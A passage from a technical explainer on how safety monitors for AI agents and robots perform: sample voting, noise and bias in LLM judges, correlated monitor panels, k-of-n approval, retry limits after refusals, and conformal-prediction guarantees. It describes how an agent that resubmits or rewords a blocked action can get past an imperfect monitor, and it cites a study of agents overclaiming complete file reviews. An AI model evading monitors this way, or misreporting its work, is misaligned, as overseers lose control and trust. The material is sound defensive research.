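| First draw that doesn't delete, or halt if all five do | 0% | 0% |

Voting nearly halves the risk at each step but doesn't change the risk over the whole run. It makes deleting and leaving rarer by the same amount, so the agent spends longer looking around before it does one or the other. Voting can also raise the risk, because it favours whichever action the policy is already most likely to choose. If the agent had a 60% chance of deleting and a 40% chance of leaving, a vote among five draws would choose deleting 68% of the time.

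The zeros in the last row require the check to catch every deletion. If half of the deletions happen inside scripts that the check wrongly passes, choosing the first draw that passes gives an 11% chance of deletion at each step and 33% over the run. That is better than 50%, but the check can't detect any of the remaining deletions.

Selection has mixed effects on ordinary performance too. For Lee and colleagues' agent, executing the most common of ten draws raised success on one web benchmark from 38.8% to 43.2%. On another, with longer tasks, voting among 20 draws lowered success from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because equivalent actions written differently split the vote. On that second benchmark, having the model choose among five candidates led to 27.4% success, compared with 20.2% for voting. But on the first benchmark, tasks in which the model overruled a strong majority at least once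 succeeded 35.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rest. Longer tasks offer more chances to overrule a majority and may also be harder, so the overruling may not explain the whole gap.

Agreement among draws seems more useful for deciding whether to act than for deciding what to do. In Mehta's experiment, taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left about 40% of the questions unanswered. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained about one point. A monitor could likewise switch to the fallback when the draws disagree, but it would still miss errors that all the draws share.

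With a robot, another option is to average the draws. *SentryVLA* (2026) includes this among its comparison methods, along with executing the first draw or a random one, which are equivalent because the draws are independent. The average can be an action that the policy would never choose. If half of the draws steer left around a post and half steer right, the average steers straight into it.

Evidence about one of these policies doesn't transfer to another. Adding voting changes the policy, just as a new prompt does, so earlier test runs are not evidence about the new policy. Even within a single step, the estimated chance of deletion from the archived draws is 20%, while the voting agent would delete 12% of the time. As with an approved plan, the system has to execute one of the stored draws, because generating the action again would produce one that the monitor hasn't inspected.

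## Do several monitors or repeated votes give a steadier verdict?

A language model used as a monitor can give different verdicts on the same stored action. Combining several verdicts from the same monitor makes the result steadier but hardly more accurate. Using several different models can improve accuracy, though by much less than the number of models suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

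### How often a verdict changes

Most measurements come from research on *judges*, which are language models that grade the output of other models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer. Each judge ran at temperature zero and repeated every comparison ten times. The steadiest judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and the least steady changed up to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts overall. It was perfectly consistent on roughly seven comparisons in eight and changed about 40% of its verdicts on the rest.

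Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that pair. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because the changes were concentrated in a few questions. Each judge had rates above 20% on 8 of the 29. This was a hard test because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality. The order of the two answers also varied at random, so some of the changes may be reactions to the order.

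A third study is closer to monitoring. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review a set of files and report on them. For each of 774 incomplete reviews, a judge received the report and a list of the files the agent never opened, then decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed a complete review. The judge assessed the same evidence eight times and reached the same verdict every time on 705 reviews (91.1%). For most of the other 69, the verdicts were split between leaving the gap out and making a false claim, both of which count as misleading.

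Ayyagari and Yagubyan tested verdicts on which of two answers is better, a question that may have no right answer. A safety monitor checks one action against a rule, and most actions are nowhere near breaking it, so its verdicts could well change less often on average. The changes would probably still be concentrated in borderline cases, such as a script that might or might not reach the archive, rather than clear ones, such as `rm -r archive`. Noise also matters more for a monitor than for a leaderboard, because a monitor acts on one verdict at a time. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini's changes averaged out over thousands of verdicts, and the top of the ranking stayed the same in all ten repeats.

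The direct evidence on safety verdicts is similar. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), general language models used as safety judges changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts when given the same case again. Purpose-built safety classifiers changed at most 1%. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) ran its monitors at temperature 1 and found that repeated scores for one run varied little compared with the uncertainty from the choice of test runs. That is reassuring for a benchmark average, but it is weak evidence that the verdict on a single run will be steady when its score is close to the switching threshold.

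### Noise and bias

A steady verdict can still be wrong. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) had three judges rate 84 agent actions as safe or unsafe, three times each at temperature zero. Each judge gave the same verdict all three times on 94.0% to 98.8% of the actions, but the judges agreed with the human reference labels on only 73% to 77%. Judges made nearly all of their errors in all three runs. Shang and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases, so the judges are probably more accurate in ordinary use.

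To see why repetition doesn't help with those, write the monitor's score on call $i$ as

$$s_i = r + b + e_i,$$

where $r$ is the true risk, $b$ is the monitor's bias on this case, and $e_i$ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ independent calls reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt n$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. Suppose the file agent is in the archive, where the risk is 0.5, and the monitor has also read the outdated note saying that the archive is obsolete. If its scores average 0.2, more calls bring the mean closer to 0.2, which is safely below the switching threshold of 0.3.

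Taking the majority of repeated votes makes a monitor's usual answer more likely to be the verdict. If a monitor flags an action in 80% of calls, the majority of 11 calls flags it 99% of the time. If it flags the action in only 40% of calls, the majority of 11 flags it just 25% of the time, so voting makes a missed detection more likely. Yagubyan found that it took 11 votes on average to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability. That is a useful guide to finding a judge's usual answer, which may be wrong.

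Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score 2,904 recorded runs for failures that included unwanted deletions, and found that some models consistently gave more severe scores than others. A separate threshold for each model can compensate for a constant difference, but not for an error that depends on the case or the wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), adding irrelevant details such as version numbers to the written safety policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. Repeating the same prompt would never reveal this sensitivity to wording.

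### How many votes a panel is worth

Different monitors help if they are wrong on different cases. Let $X_i$ be 1 if monitor $i$ is wrong on a randomly chosen case and 0 if it is right. Suppose each $X_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

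With $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent monitors, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Nine votes with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ are equivalent to $9/5 = 1.8$ independent votes. Adding more monitors can't raise the equivalent number of independent votes above $1/\rho$, which here is 2.

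Repeated calls to one model help least. In Shang and colleagues' tests, two calls to the same judge disagreed on at most 4% of the actions, although each was wrong on about a quarter. This implies a correlation of at least 0.9 between calls, so even an unlimited number would be worth only about 1.1 independent votes.

Panels of different models do better, but not by as much as their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested open models and some of the strongest commercial ones, including on a safety dataset.

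| Panel | Votes | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok on safety data | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six commercial and five open models on safety data | 11 | 0.25 | 3.1 |

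Using the same model with a different prompt seems to add little. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different prompt styles were no less correlated than judges with the same style. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

Choosing models from different developers does not reliably help either. Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Among Hossain and colleagues' strongest judges, the two correlations were nearly equal. Strong judges shared far fewer errors with weak ones, so the mixed panel in the table is worth more votes.

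Making votes more independent doesn't always make the verdict more accurate, because the formula describes only the variance of the average error. On the safety data, the three strongest judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 71% of the time. On a general dataset, the three strong judges were more accurate than the mixed panel, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%.

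A verdict is still more likely to be right when different models agree on it. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the questions where they were unanimous, which is more than the 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent, but the majority was wrong on 37% of the questions where they split. Shang and colleagues' five judges agreed on 38 of 84 actions and were right about 37 of them, while the majority was right about only 29 of the other 46. A designer could therefore send split verdicts to a person, though on these difficult cases that person would have to review more than half of the actions.

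### Variety or one good monitor

Two studies of monitors that look for hidden sabotage in code have results that seem to conflict on whether combining different monitors helps. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* built 12 monitors from one model, GPT-4.1-mini, using different prompts and fine-tuning. The best combination of three improved detection 2.4 times as much as using the same computation on a baseline monitor. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested 24 open models from nine families on the same kind of task. Adding a monitor from another family brought no detectable benefit, and a typical panel did worse than its best member.

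Most of the disagreement comes from whether a panel is compared with an average monitor or the best one. Jha reproduced the first result with six prompts for one model, using a detection score on which random guessing gets 0.05 and perfect detection gets 1. The best panel scored 0.226, which was 52% higher than the ordinary prompt (0.149) but about the same as the best single prompt (0.228).

Jha also explains why low correlation between monitors is a poor guide to choosing panel members. Good monitors agree because they detect the same real attacks. Weak ones make different mistakes, so selecting for disagreement can fill a panel with weak monitors. The gain from combining monitors shrank as the members improved, but Jha tested no model above 32 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial monitors may behave differently. A designer needs labelled examples to find the best monitor. Without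 them, a panel gives some protection against picking a bad one.

With labelled examples, the designer can also use the scores better than a vote does. The likelihood ratio

$$L = \frac{\Pr(s_1, s_2 \mid \text{bad action})}{\Pr(s_1, s_2 \mid \text{good action})}$$

takes shared errors into account, because a second score that nearly copies the first hardly changes $L$. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* uses such ratios to decide which monitors are worth running and where to spend a limited number of interventions. In a code review test, this more than doubled the share of bad outputs caught by a naive combination.

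A panel also needs a rule for members that fail. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes an ensemble that detects AI-generated images. When one member returned no valid number, the learned combination rule gave a meaningless answer with a stated probability of 0.9995. A fixed rule that required a minimum number of working members and averaged their outputs prevented the observed errors. For the file agent, a monitor that times out should not count as an approval.

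### Ensembles for controllers

For neural-network controllers, an ensemble is usually several networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The monitor measures how much their outputs differ and switches to the fallback when the difference is large. Designers hope the networks will agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones.

Monitors that share a mistake may still agree. Suppose five networks have learned to predict a car's stopping distance from data on dry roads. At speed 4, all five predict a distance of 8. On ice, with half the braking force, the car needs 16. If a wall is 10 away, all five networks wrongly predict that the car will stop in time.

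Disagreement can also be harmless, as when one network steers left around a post and another steers right. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) studied robot policies that turn random noise into an action, and found that most disagreement between ensemble members came from choosing different valid alternatives. Giving every member the same starting noise reduced this kind of disagreement to 17% to 57% of its previous level, while keeping 62% to 93% of the smaller differences between actions of the same kind. This works because the members share an architecture and training data, so they respond to noise in similar ways. That similarity also makes shared mistakes more likely.

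Mixing different kinds of model can help. *Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods* (2025) combined neural networks with decision trees to identify the plasma state in a fusion reactor. In one robustness test, the ensemble relied more on the trees and still identified the main phases correctly. The trees were less accurate around transitions between phases, where a reliable answer would matter most for control.

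### Approval by k of n checkers

With *k-of-n approval*, an action goes ahead only if at least $k$ of $n$ checkers approve it. If each checker independently approves with probability $a$, the action passes with probability

$$P(n,k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}a^i(1-a)^{n-i}.$$

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, built a system around this rule. A generator proposes an output, and a checker model votes on it several times. If too few votes approve it, the generator makes new outputs until one passes. In one test, the generator was a customer-service chatbot that must not reveal a password. A checker approved 18.4% of the answers that leaked the password and 95.3% of those that didn't. If the checks were independent, the formula would give the following results.

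| Approvals required | Leaks that pass | Safe answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 18.4% | 4.7% |
| 1 of 6 | 70% | Almost none |
| 3 of 6 | 8.0% | 0.01% |
| 4 of 6 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 6 of 6 | 0.004% | 25% |

The share of accepted outputs that are bad also depends on how often the generator produces bad ones. If that probability is $b$, and bad and good outputs pass with probabilities $p_b$ and $p_g$, the share is

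$$\frac{b\,p_b}{b\,p_b+(1-b)\,p_g}.$$

The chatbot leaked the password in 11 of 50 answers without checks, and in 32 of 1,000 accepted answers with six checkers. In a second test, GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer to a mathematics problem 62% of the time after a user insisted on it. Checking reduced this to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. Watts and Sokol report requiring four approvals out of six. But for the mathematics test, their formula gives an error rate of 3.7% with four approvals and 15.4% with three, so the threshold in the experiments was probably three.

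The formula treats all bad outputs as equally easy to detect. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) instead lets the approval probability $V$ vary between bad outputs. If all $t$ checks must approve, a bad output passes with probability $\mathbb{E}[V^t]$. If every bad output has a 5% chance of approval, three checks let through $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. If 5% of bad outputs always pass and the rest never do, three checks let through 5%, the same as one check.

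Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially with cost, provided that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible outputs is huge. Their estimate that about 160 times the cost would reduce leaks to one in a trillion is therefore hard to believe, especially since it rests on only 50 sampled answers. If 1% of answers contained a leak that every checker approves, a sample of 50 would include none of them 61% of the time, and the failure rate would stay above 1% no matter how many checkers voted.

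The loop also depends on the generator sometimes producing a good output. If the outdated note leads the file agent to propose deleting the archive every time, $b$ is 1 and every accepted output is bad. At a pass rate of 1.3%, the loop would run for about 80 rounds on average before the agent deleted the archive.

### Retries after a refusal

Any agent that can submit an action again after a refusal creates the same problem. If each check independently misses a bad action 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 submissions passes is

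$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are random. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same action, and is wrong on 5% of actions, then 20 identical submissions are no more likely to pass than one. A steadier verdict therefore helps here even when it is no more accurate. But an agent that rewrites the command each time may eventually find a version that the monitor misses.

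Agents retry blocked actions even when they aren't trying to evade the monitor. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-2B had 271 calls blocked, covering 141 different actions. The software around an agent may also retry automatically. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes an option to ask the model again up to five times after a content filter blocks its reply. If the filter missed 5% of bad replies, a model that gave a bad reply every time would have a 26% chance of getting one through within six tries.

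One remedy is to store the verdict, so that a repeated action gets the earlier refusal instead of a new check. The store has to match actions by their effect, or a reworded command would get a new check. Storing verdicts also makes a false alarm permanent, so the agent needs a way to ask a person. If something relevant changes, such as the owner giving permission to delete the archive, the stored verdict should expire.

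Another remedy is to limit the number of attempts. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a system in which all versions of a request share a budget of $K$ retries. The system ignores duplicates and accepts a new version only if it fixes part of the problem or the situation has changed. Once the budget runs out, the system rejects the request permanently or passes it to a person. With $K = 2$ and an independent 5% chance of missing a bad action on each attempt, the action has a 14% chance of passing. Requiring two independent approvals on each attempt would lower this to 0.7%, but shared errors would make the real figure higher.

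Explaining a refusal to the agent can reduce pointless retries. When *LEANGUARD* gave agents feedback, blocked calls across all models fell from 983 to 719, and agents more often met the missing requirement, for example by getting the user's confirmation. Feedback could also show an agent which wording to avoid, so the number of attempts still needs a limit. *OSGuard* (2026) returns a short explanation with each refusal and allows a fixed number of revisions.

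Logs recorded while the monitor never refused anything can't show how much harm follows a refusal. *agent-risk* (2026) saves a copy of the environment before every step with a high risk score, so the tester can rerun only what happens after a refusal. For two monitors that allowed retries, 7,200 recorded runs alone were not enough to decide whether either was acceptable. With the reruns, the tester approved one and rejected the other. Live tests led to the same decisions, but the reruns needed only 15% as many agent calls.

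## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a monitor?

Conformal prediction uses a monitor's past errors to set a limit on its next error. The limit holds at a rate the designer chooses, even if the monitor's predictions are poor. But that rate is an average over all runs, so a monitor can meet it and still fail in every one of the rare runs it was built to catch.

### From past errors to a bound

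Suppose a car's monitor predicts, at a fixed point in each run, how much room the car will have left when it stops before a wall. This safety margin is negative if the car needs more room than there is. The designer also has a calibration set of 99 past runs that played no part in building the predictor, and computes a score for each:

$$R_i = \text{predicted margin}_i - \text{actual margin}_i.$$

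A large score means that the prediction was dangerously optimistic. The designer picks an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sorts the $n$ scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $C$. With 99 runs and an error rate of 5%, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 1.5 and the monitor predicts a margin of 4 for a new run, the designer can state that the actual margin will be at least 2.5. Statements made this way are right at least 95% of the time.

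To see why, we can rank the new run's score with the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. If the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than $C$. The bound is valid however good or bad the predictor is, but a bad predictor produces large scores and so a large $C$, which may make the bound too loose to use.

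Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that when $n < (1-\alpha)/\alpha$, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the only valid bound is infinite. The designer therefore needs at least 19 runs for an error rate of 5%, 99 for 1%, and 999 for 0.1%. This version of the method is called *split* conformal prediction because the designer splits the data into training runs and calibration runs. The calibration runs are kept separate because a predictor's errors are usually smaller on its own training runs than on new ones.

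The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, which matters to a designer who calibrates once and then uses the monitor for a year. For a given set of 99 runs, the bound covers a fixed but unknown share of later runs. If the scores are continuous, that share follows a beta distribution across possible calibration sets, with a mean of 95%, a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and a 2.5% chance of falling below 90%. Taking the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th gives the designer 96% confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of later runs.

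### Margins for rules about time

"Stop before the wall" has an obvious margin, but many rules involve deadlines or sequences of events. *Signal temporal logic* is a language for writing such rules so that a program can compute a margin for each. Its basic conditions have the form $h(x_t) \ge 0$, where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$. Larger rules combine these conditions with "and", "not", and operators that refer to a window of time:

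| Rule | Margin |
|---|---|
| The condition holds now | $h(x_t)$ |
| A and B | The smaller of the two margins |
| Always A within the window | The smallest margin of A in the window |
| Eventually A within the window | The largest margin of A in the window |

For example, one rule for a self-driving car applies whenever the car is more than 1.25 units from the centre of its lane. Within five seconds, the car must begin a five-second stretch in which it stays within 1.25 units of the centre. The margin of a stretch is 1.25 minus the car's largest distance from the centre during it, and the "eventually" operator takes the largest margin among the stretches that start in time. The method needs finite time windows so that a finite run is enough to determine whether the car met the rule.

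### Tests on an aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues use these margins in a monitor for controllers. A neural network reads the run so far and predicts the remaining states. The monitor computes the margin $\hat\rho$ of the predicted run and clears the run only if

$$\hat\rho - C > 0.$$

Otherwise it raises an alarm. $C$ comes from the calibration runs exactly as above.

The first test used a simulator of an F-16 performing a manoeuvre to avoid the ground. The monitor was calibrated on 5,680 runs and had to predict whether the aircraft would drop below 750 metres in the next two seconds. The second used a simulated car in a long left turn, steered by one of two neural-network controllers. One had learned by imitation, and the other used a learned *barrier function*, a safety margin that the steering must keep at or above zero. Each controller had 200 calibration runs and two rules,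 the one about returning to the centre and a simple limit on how far the car may stray. The target was 95% coverage, and each test used 100 new runs.

| Test | Runs within the bound | Runs cleared that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, minimum altitude | 96 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, lane limit | 95 | 1 |
| Barrier controller, lane limit | 95 | 0 |
| Imitation controller, return to centre | 98 | 1 |
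| Barrier controller, return to centre | 92 | 2 |

The 92 is low, but chance could easily produce it with 100 test runs and 200 calibration runs. The last column is hard to judge because Lindemann and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, and a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would score zero there.

They also tried an indirect method, which bounds the error of every predicted state and then computes the worst margin those bounds allow. This can show which part of a rule is at risk of being broken. But keeping the total error rate at 5% over 200 future steps leaves only 0.025% for each step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The aircraft tests had enough runs, but the car tests did not. A later version in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids dividing the error rate. It scales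 the error at each step by its typical size and scores each run by its largest scaled error.

Both methods guarantee that at most 5% of all runs will be cleared by the monitor and then break the rule. The percentage of cleared runs that break the rule can be higher. If the monitor clears only one run in ten, half of the cleared runs could break the rule without exceeding the limit.

The guarantee can be useless when violations are rare. Suppose three of the file agent's 99 calibration runs emptied the archive, deleting 40 files each, so their margin is −40. The other 96 have a margin of +1. A predictor that can't distinguish the runs predicts +1 every time, so 96 scores are 0 and three are 41. At 95% coverage, $C$ is the 95th smallest score, which is 0, and the monitor clears every run. The guarantee still holds because only about 3% of runs go wrong. At 99% coverage, $C$ is the largest score,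 41, and the monitor raises an alarm on every run. No choice of error rate makes this monitor useful, because its predictor has no information about which runs are dangerous.

### Predicting the range of outcomes

A single $C$ also ignores that some states are less predictable than others. In a random system, each state has a distribution of possible margins. The monitor in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) predicts *quantiles* of that distribution directly from the current state, without predicting the states in between. For example, if the 10% quantile is zero, one in ten of the possible continuations breaks the rule.

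A network learns the quantile at level $q$ by minimizing the *pinball loss*, which for an actual margin $y$ and a prediction $\hat y$ is

$$q\,\max(y-\hat y,\,0) + (1-q)\,\max(\hat y-y,\,0).$$

For the 5% quantile, the loss is 0.95 for each unit the prediction is too high and 0.05 for each unit it is too low. The average loss is smallest when the prediction is too high in 5% of cases and too low in the other 95%, which makes it the 5% quantile. A low and a high quantile form an interval. The learned quantiles may be wrong, so the designer uses calibration runs to measure how far actual margins fall outside the interval, then widens it by the conformal $C$.

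The monitor then gives one of three verdicts. If the whole interval is above zero, the run will probably satisfy the rule, and if it is all below zero, the run will probably break it. If the interval includes zero, the state is uncertain. The calculation takes one pass through a network, so the monitor doesn't have to simulate many continuations while the system waits. However, each rule needs its own network, whereas Lindemann and colleagues can reuse their state predictor when the rule changes. Cairoli and colleagues avoid some of this training by combining existing monitors for rules such as "A and B". They also assume that the future depends only on the current state, an assumption Lindemann and colleagues don't need.

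An interval is a poor summary when the outcomes fall into separate groups. Once the file agent is in the archive, half of its runs end with a margin of +1 and half with −40. A 95% interval has to include both, so the verdict is "uncertain". A risk estimate of 0.5 would be more informative to the designer. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) studies such systems.

### Average coverage and rare dangers

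Suppose four of the car's 99 calibration runs were on ice and 95 were on dry roads. Like the ensemble trained on dry roads, the predictor expects the car to stop 2 units short of a wall 10 units away. On ice the actual margin is −6, so the score is 2 − (−6) = 8. The four icy runs have the four highest scores, so $C$, the 95th smallest score, is the largest error on a dry road, 1.5. On the next icy road, the monitor computes $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ and clears the run, and the car hits the wall. The monitor will make the same mistake on every icy road, even though its average coverage will still be about 95%.

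Statisticians call this average *marginal* coverage. *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from two stronger guarantees. *Sign-conditional* coverage means the interval contains the actual margin at the stated rate among runs that satisfy the rule and, separately, among runs that break it. *Input-conditional* coverage means the interval contains the actual margin at that rate among runs from each starting state.

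A designer would ideally want input-conditional coverage, but no method can provide it without further assumptions. If the possible states are continuous, there may be no calibration runs from the exact current state, and runs from other states prove nothing about it. Cairoli and colleagues therefore approximate input-conditional coverage by giving more weight to calibration runs that started near the current state. This should work if nearby states behave alike. It won't help on ice if the state contains only distance and speed, since the icy and dry runs then look identical.

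If the monitor can detect ice, the simplest remedy is to calibrate separately on icy runs. A 5% error rate requires 19 icy runs, which takes about 470 runs to collect if four in every 99 are icy. The designer also has to know in advance that ice matters.

### Calibrating on runs that went wrong

The most useful of these guarantees for a safety monitor is a limit on missed detections, which requires a calibration set of unsafe runs. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes such a set for a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle is either empty or full of rice, and the arm must not spill any. A learned model predicts the results of the arm's next movements and estimates the probability of a spill at each predicted step. If the highest probability reaches the switching threshold, the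 robot switches to a fallback such as holding still.

One version of the monitor had only a camera, which can't see into the bottle. The other also had a touch sensor on the robot's finger. Before calibration, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch did so only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues then let the robot spill rice 50 times and set a target of at most 12% missed detections. The score was 1 minus the predicted probability of a spill, so a confident miss got a high score. The formula sets the threshold at the 45th smallest of the 50 scores, which corresponds to the sixth-lowest predicted probability. They tested each monitor on 50 new runs with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

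| Monitor | Threshold | Full bottle: spilled anyway | Empty bottle: needless fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 40% |

Both monitors missed 7 spills out of 50, close to the 6 that the target allows, but they differed in their false alarms. The camera-only monitor switched to the fallback in 86% of runs with a full bottle and 82% with an empty one, so it hardly distinguished between them. A monitor that ignored the camera and switched at random in 88% of runs would have met the target. Calibration sets the rate of missed detections, but the number of false alarms needed to achieve that rate depends on what the monitor can observe.

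Unsafe runs were easy to collect for the robot, because spilled rice does little harm and the policy had been trained to spill. Most designers have far fewer. To limit missed detections to 5%, the designer of the file agent needs at least 19 runs that emptied an archive, which takes about 630 runs on test copies if the violation probability is 3%. A limit of 1% requires 99 unsafe runs, or about 3,300 runs in total. For the more careful agent, with a violation probability of 0.0003, the 1% limit would require about 330,000 runs. An engineer could produce violations faster by planting tempting links, but a threshold calibrated on planted cases may not suit violations that arise on their own.

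A limit on false alarms is much easier to get, because it needs only safe runs. If the designer takes the highest risk score from each of 99 safe runs and sets the threshold just above the 95th smallest, a new safe run has at most a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. This gives no information about how many unsafe runs the monitor will miss.

### When the data change

These guarantees all assume that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. An ordinary software update can make this assumption false. The designer then has to collect a new calibration set, just as a tester has to restart the count of clean runs.

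The monitor's interventions distort calibration data just as they distort a model learned online. A new calibration set contains none of the runs that the monitor halted, which may be the ones with the largest errors. If the monitor switches to a fallback instead, the recorded margin is the one the fallback achieved. The designer has to let some flagged runs continue, preferably in a simulator, to find out what the main controller would have done.

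Steps within one run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before, so checking 99 runs at 20 points each gives 99 calibration examples, not 1,980. The guarantee also covers only a single check, made at a time chosen in advance, such as step 230 in the F-16 test. Repeated checks need a further correction.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues allow for some change between calibration and deployment. They assume that the designer knows an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the distance between the two distributions of runs. One such distance is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For this distance, their correction simplifies to taking the score in position

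$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

With 99 runs, an error rate of 5% and an $\varepsilon$ of 2%, the designer takes the 97th smallest score instead of the 95th. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 5%, no amount of data gives a finite bound. A change of that size could give one run in twenty an arbitrarily large error, and those runs alone would account for the full 5% error rate.

This guarantee applies to the average over all runs, so it does not ensure protection in new situations. Suppose that all 99 calibration runs were on dry roads and that 4% of the runs after deployment are on ice. The distance is then 4%, and the formula selects the largest of the 99 scores. The bound covers about 99% of dry runs and may cover no icy ones. Total coverage would then be $0.99 \times 0.96$, or about 95%, so the guarantee would hold even if the car hit the wall on every icy run.

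Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on an F-16 example in which the standard deviation of the altitude noise grew from 3 feet to 3.5. The corrected direct method reached the target of 80% coverage, but the uncorrected one didn't. They also simulated a robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector, and shifted the range of the box's starting positions by 0.01 along each horizontal axis. Both indirect methods exceeded the 80% target. This test left out runs in which the arm failed to place the box, which are among the most important for a monitor to detect.

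Zhao and colleagues found $\varepsilon$ for the robot arm by comparing 800 runs from before the shift with 800 from after it. They did this only to check their method, and suggest treating $\varepsilon$ as a tuning parameter in practice. A designer who had 800 runs from the deployed system could calibrate on those instead. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to groups of drones in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, and also acknowledge that $\varepsilon$ is often not known exactly beforehand. The guarantee then depends on a guess, but the designer can still state how large a change the monitor tolerates.

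### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution altogether. Its method adjusts the monitor's caution after each outcome, so that the average loss approaches a chosen limit whatever sequence of situations arrives. Suppose the car's monitor switches to full braking when the predicted margin is below a buffer $\lambda$. After run $t$, the designer observes a loss $\ell_t$, here 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates the buffer:

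$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

With a limit $\alpha$ of 5% and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, each violation raises the buffer by 0.095 and each clean run lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen clean runs therefore cancel out one violation. Adding up the updates over $T$ runs and rearranging gives

$$\text{average loss} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta T}.$$

The average can exceed $\alpha$ by much only if the buffer has grown a lot. The method therefore needs one assumption, that there is some level $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ at which the monitor is cautious enough to keep losses within the limit. If caution works immediately at that level, the buffer can't rise more than $\eta$ above it, and

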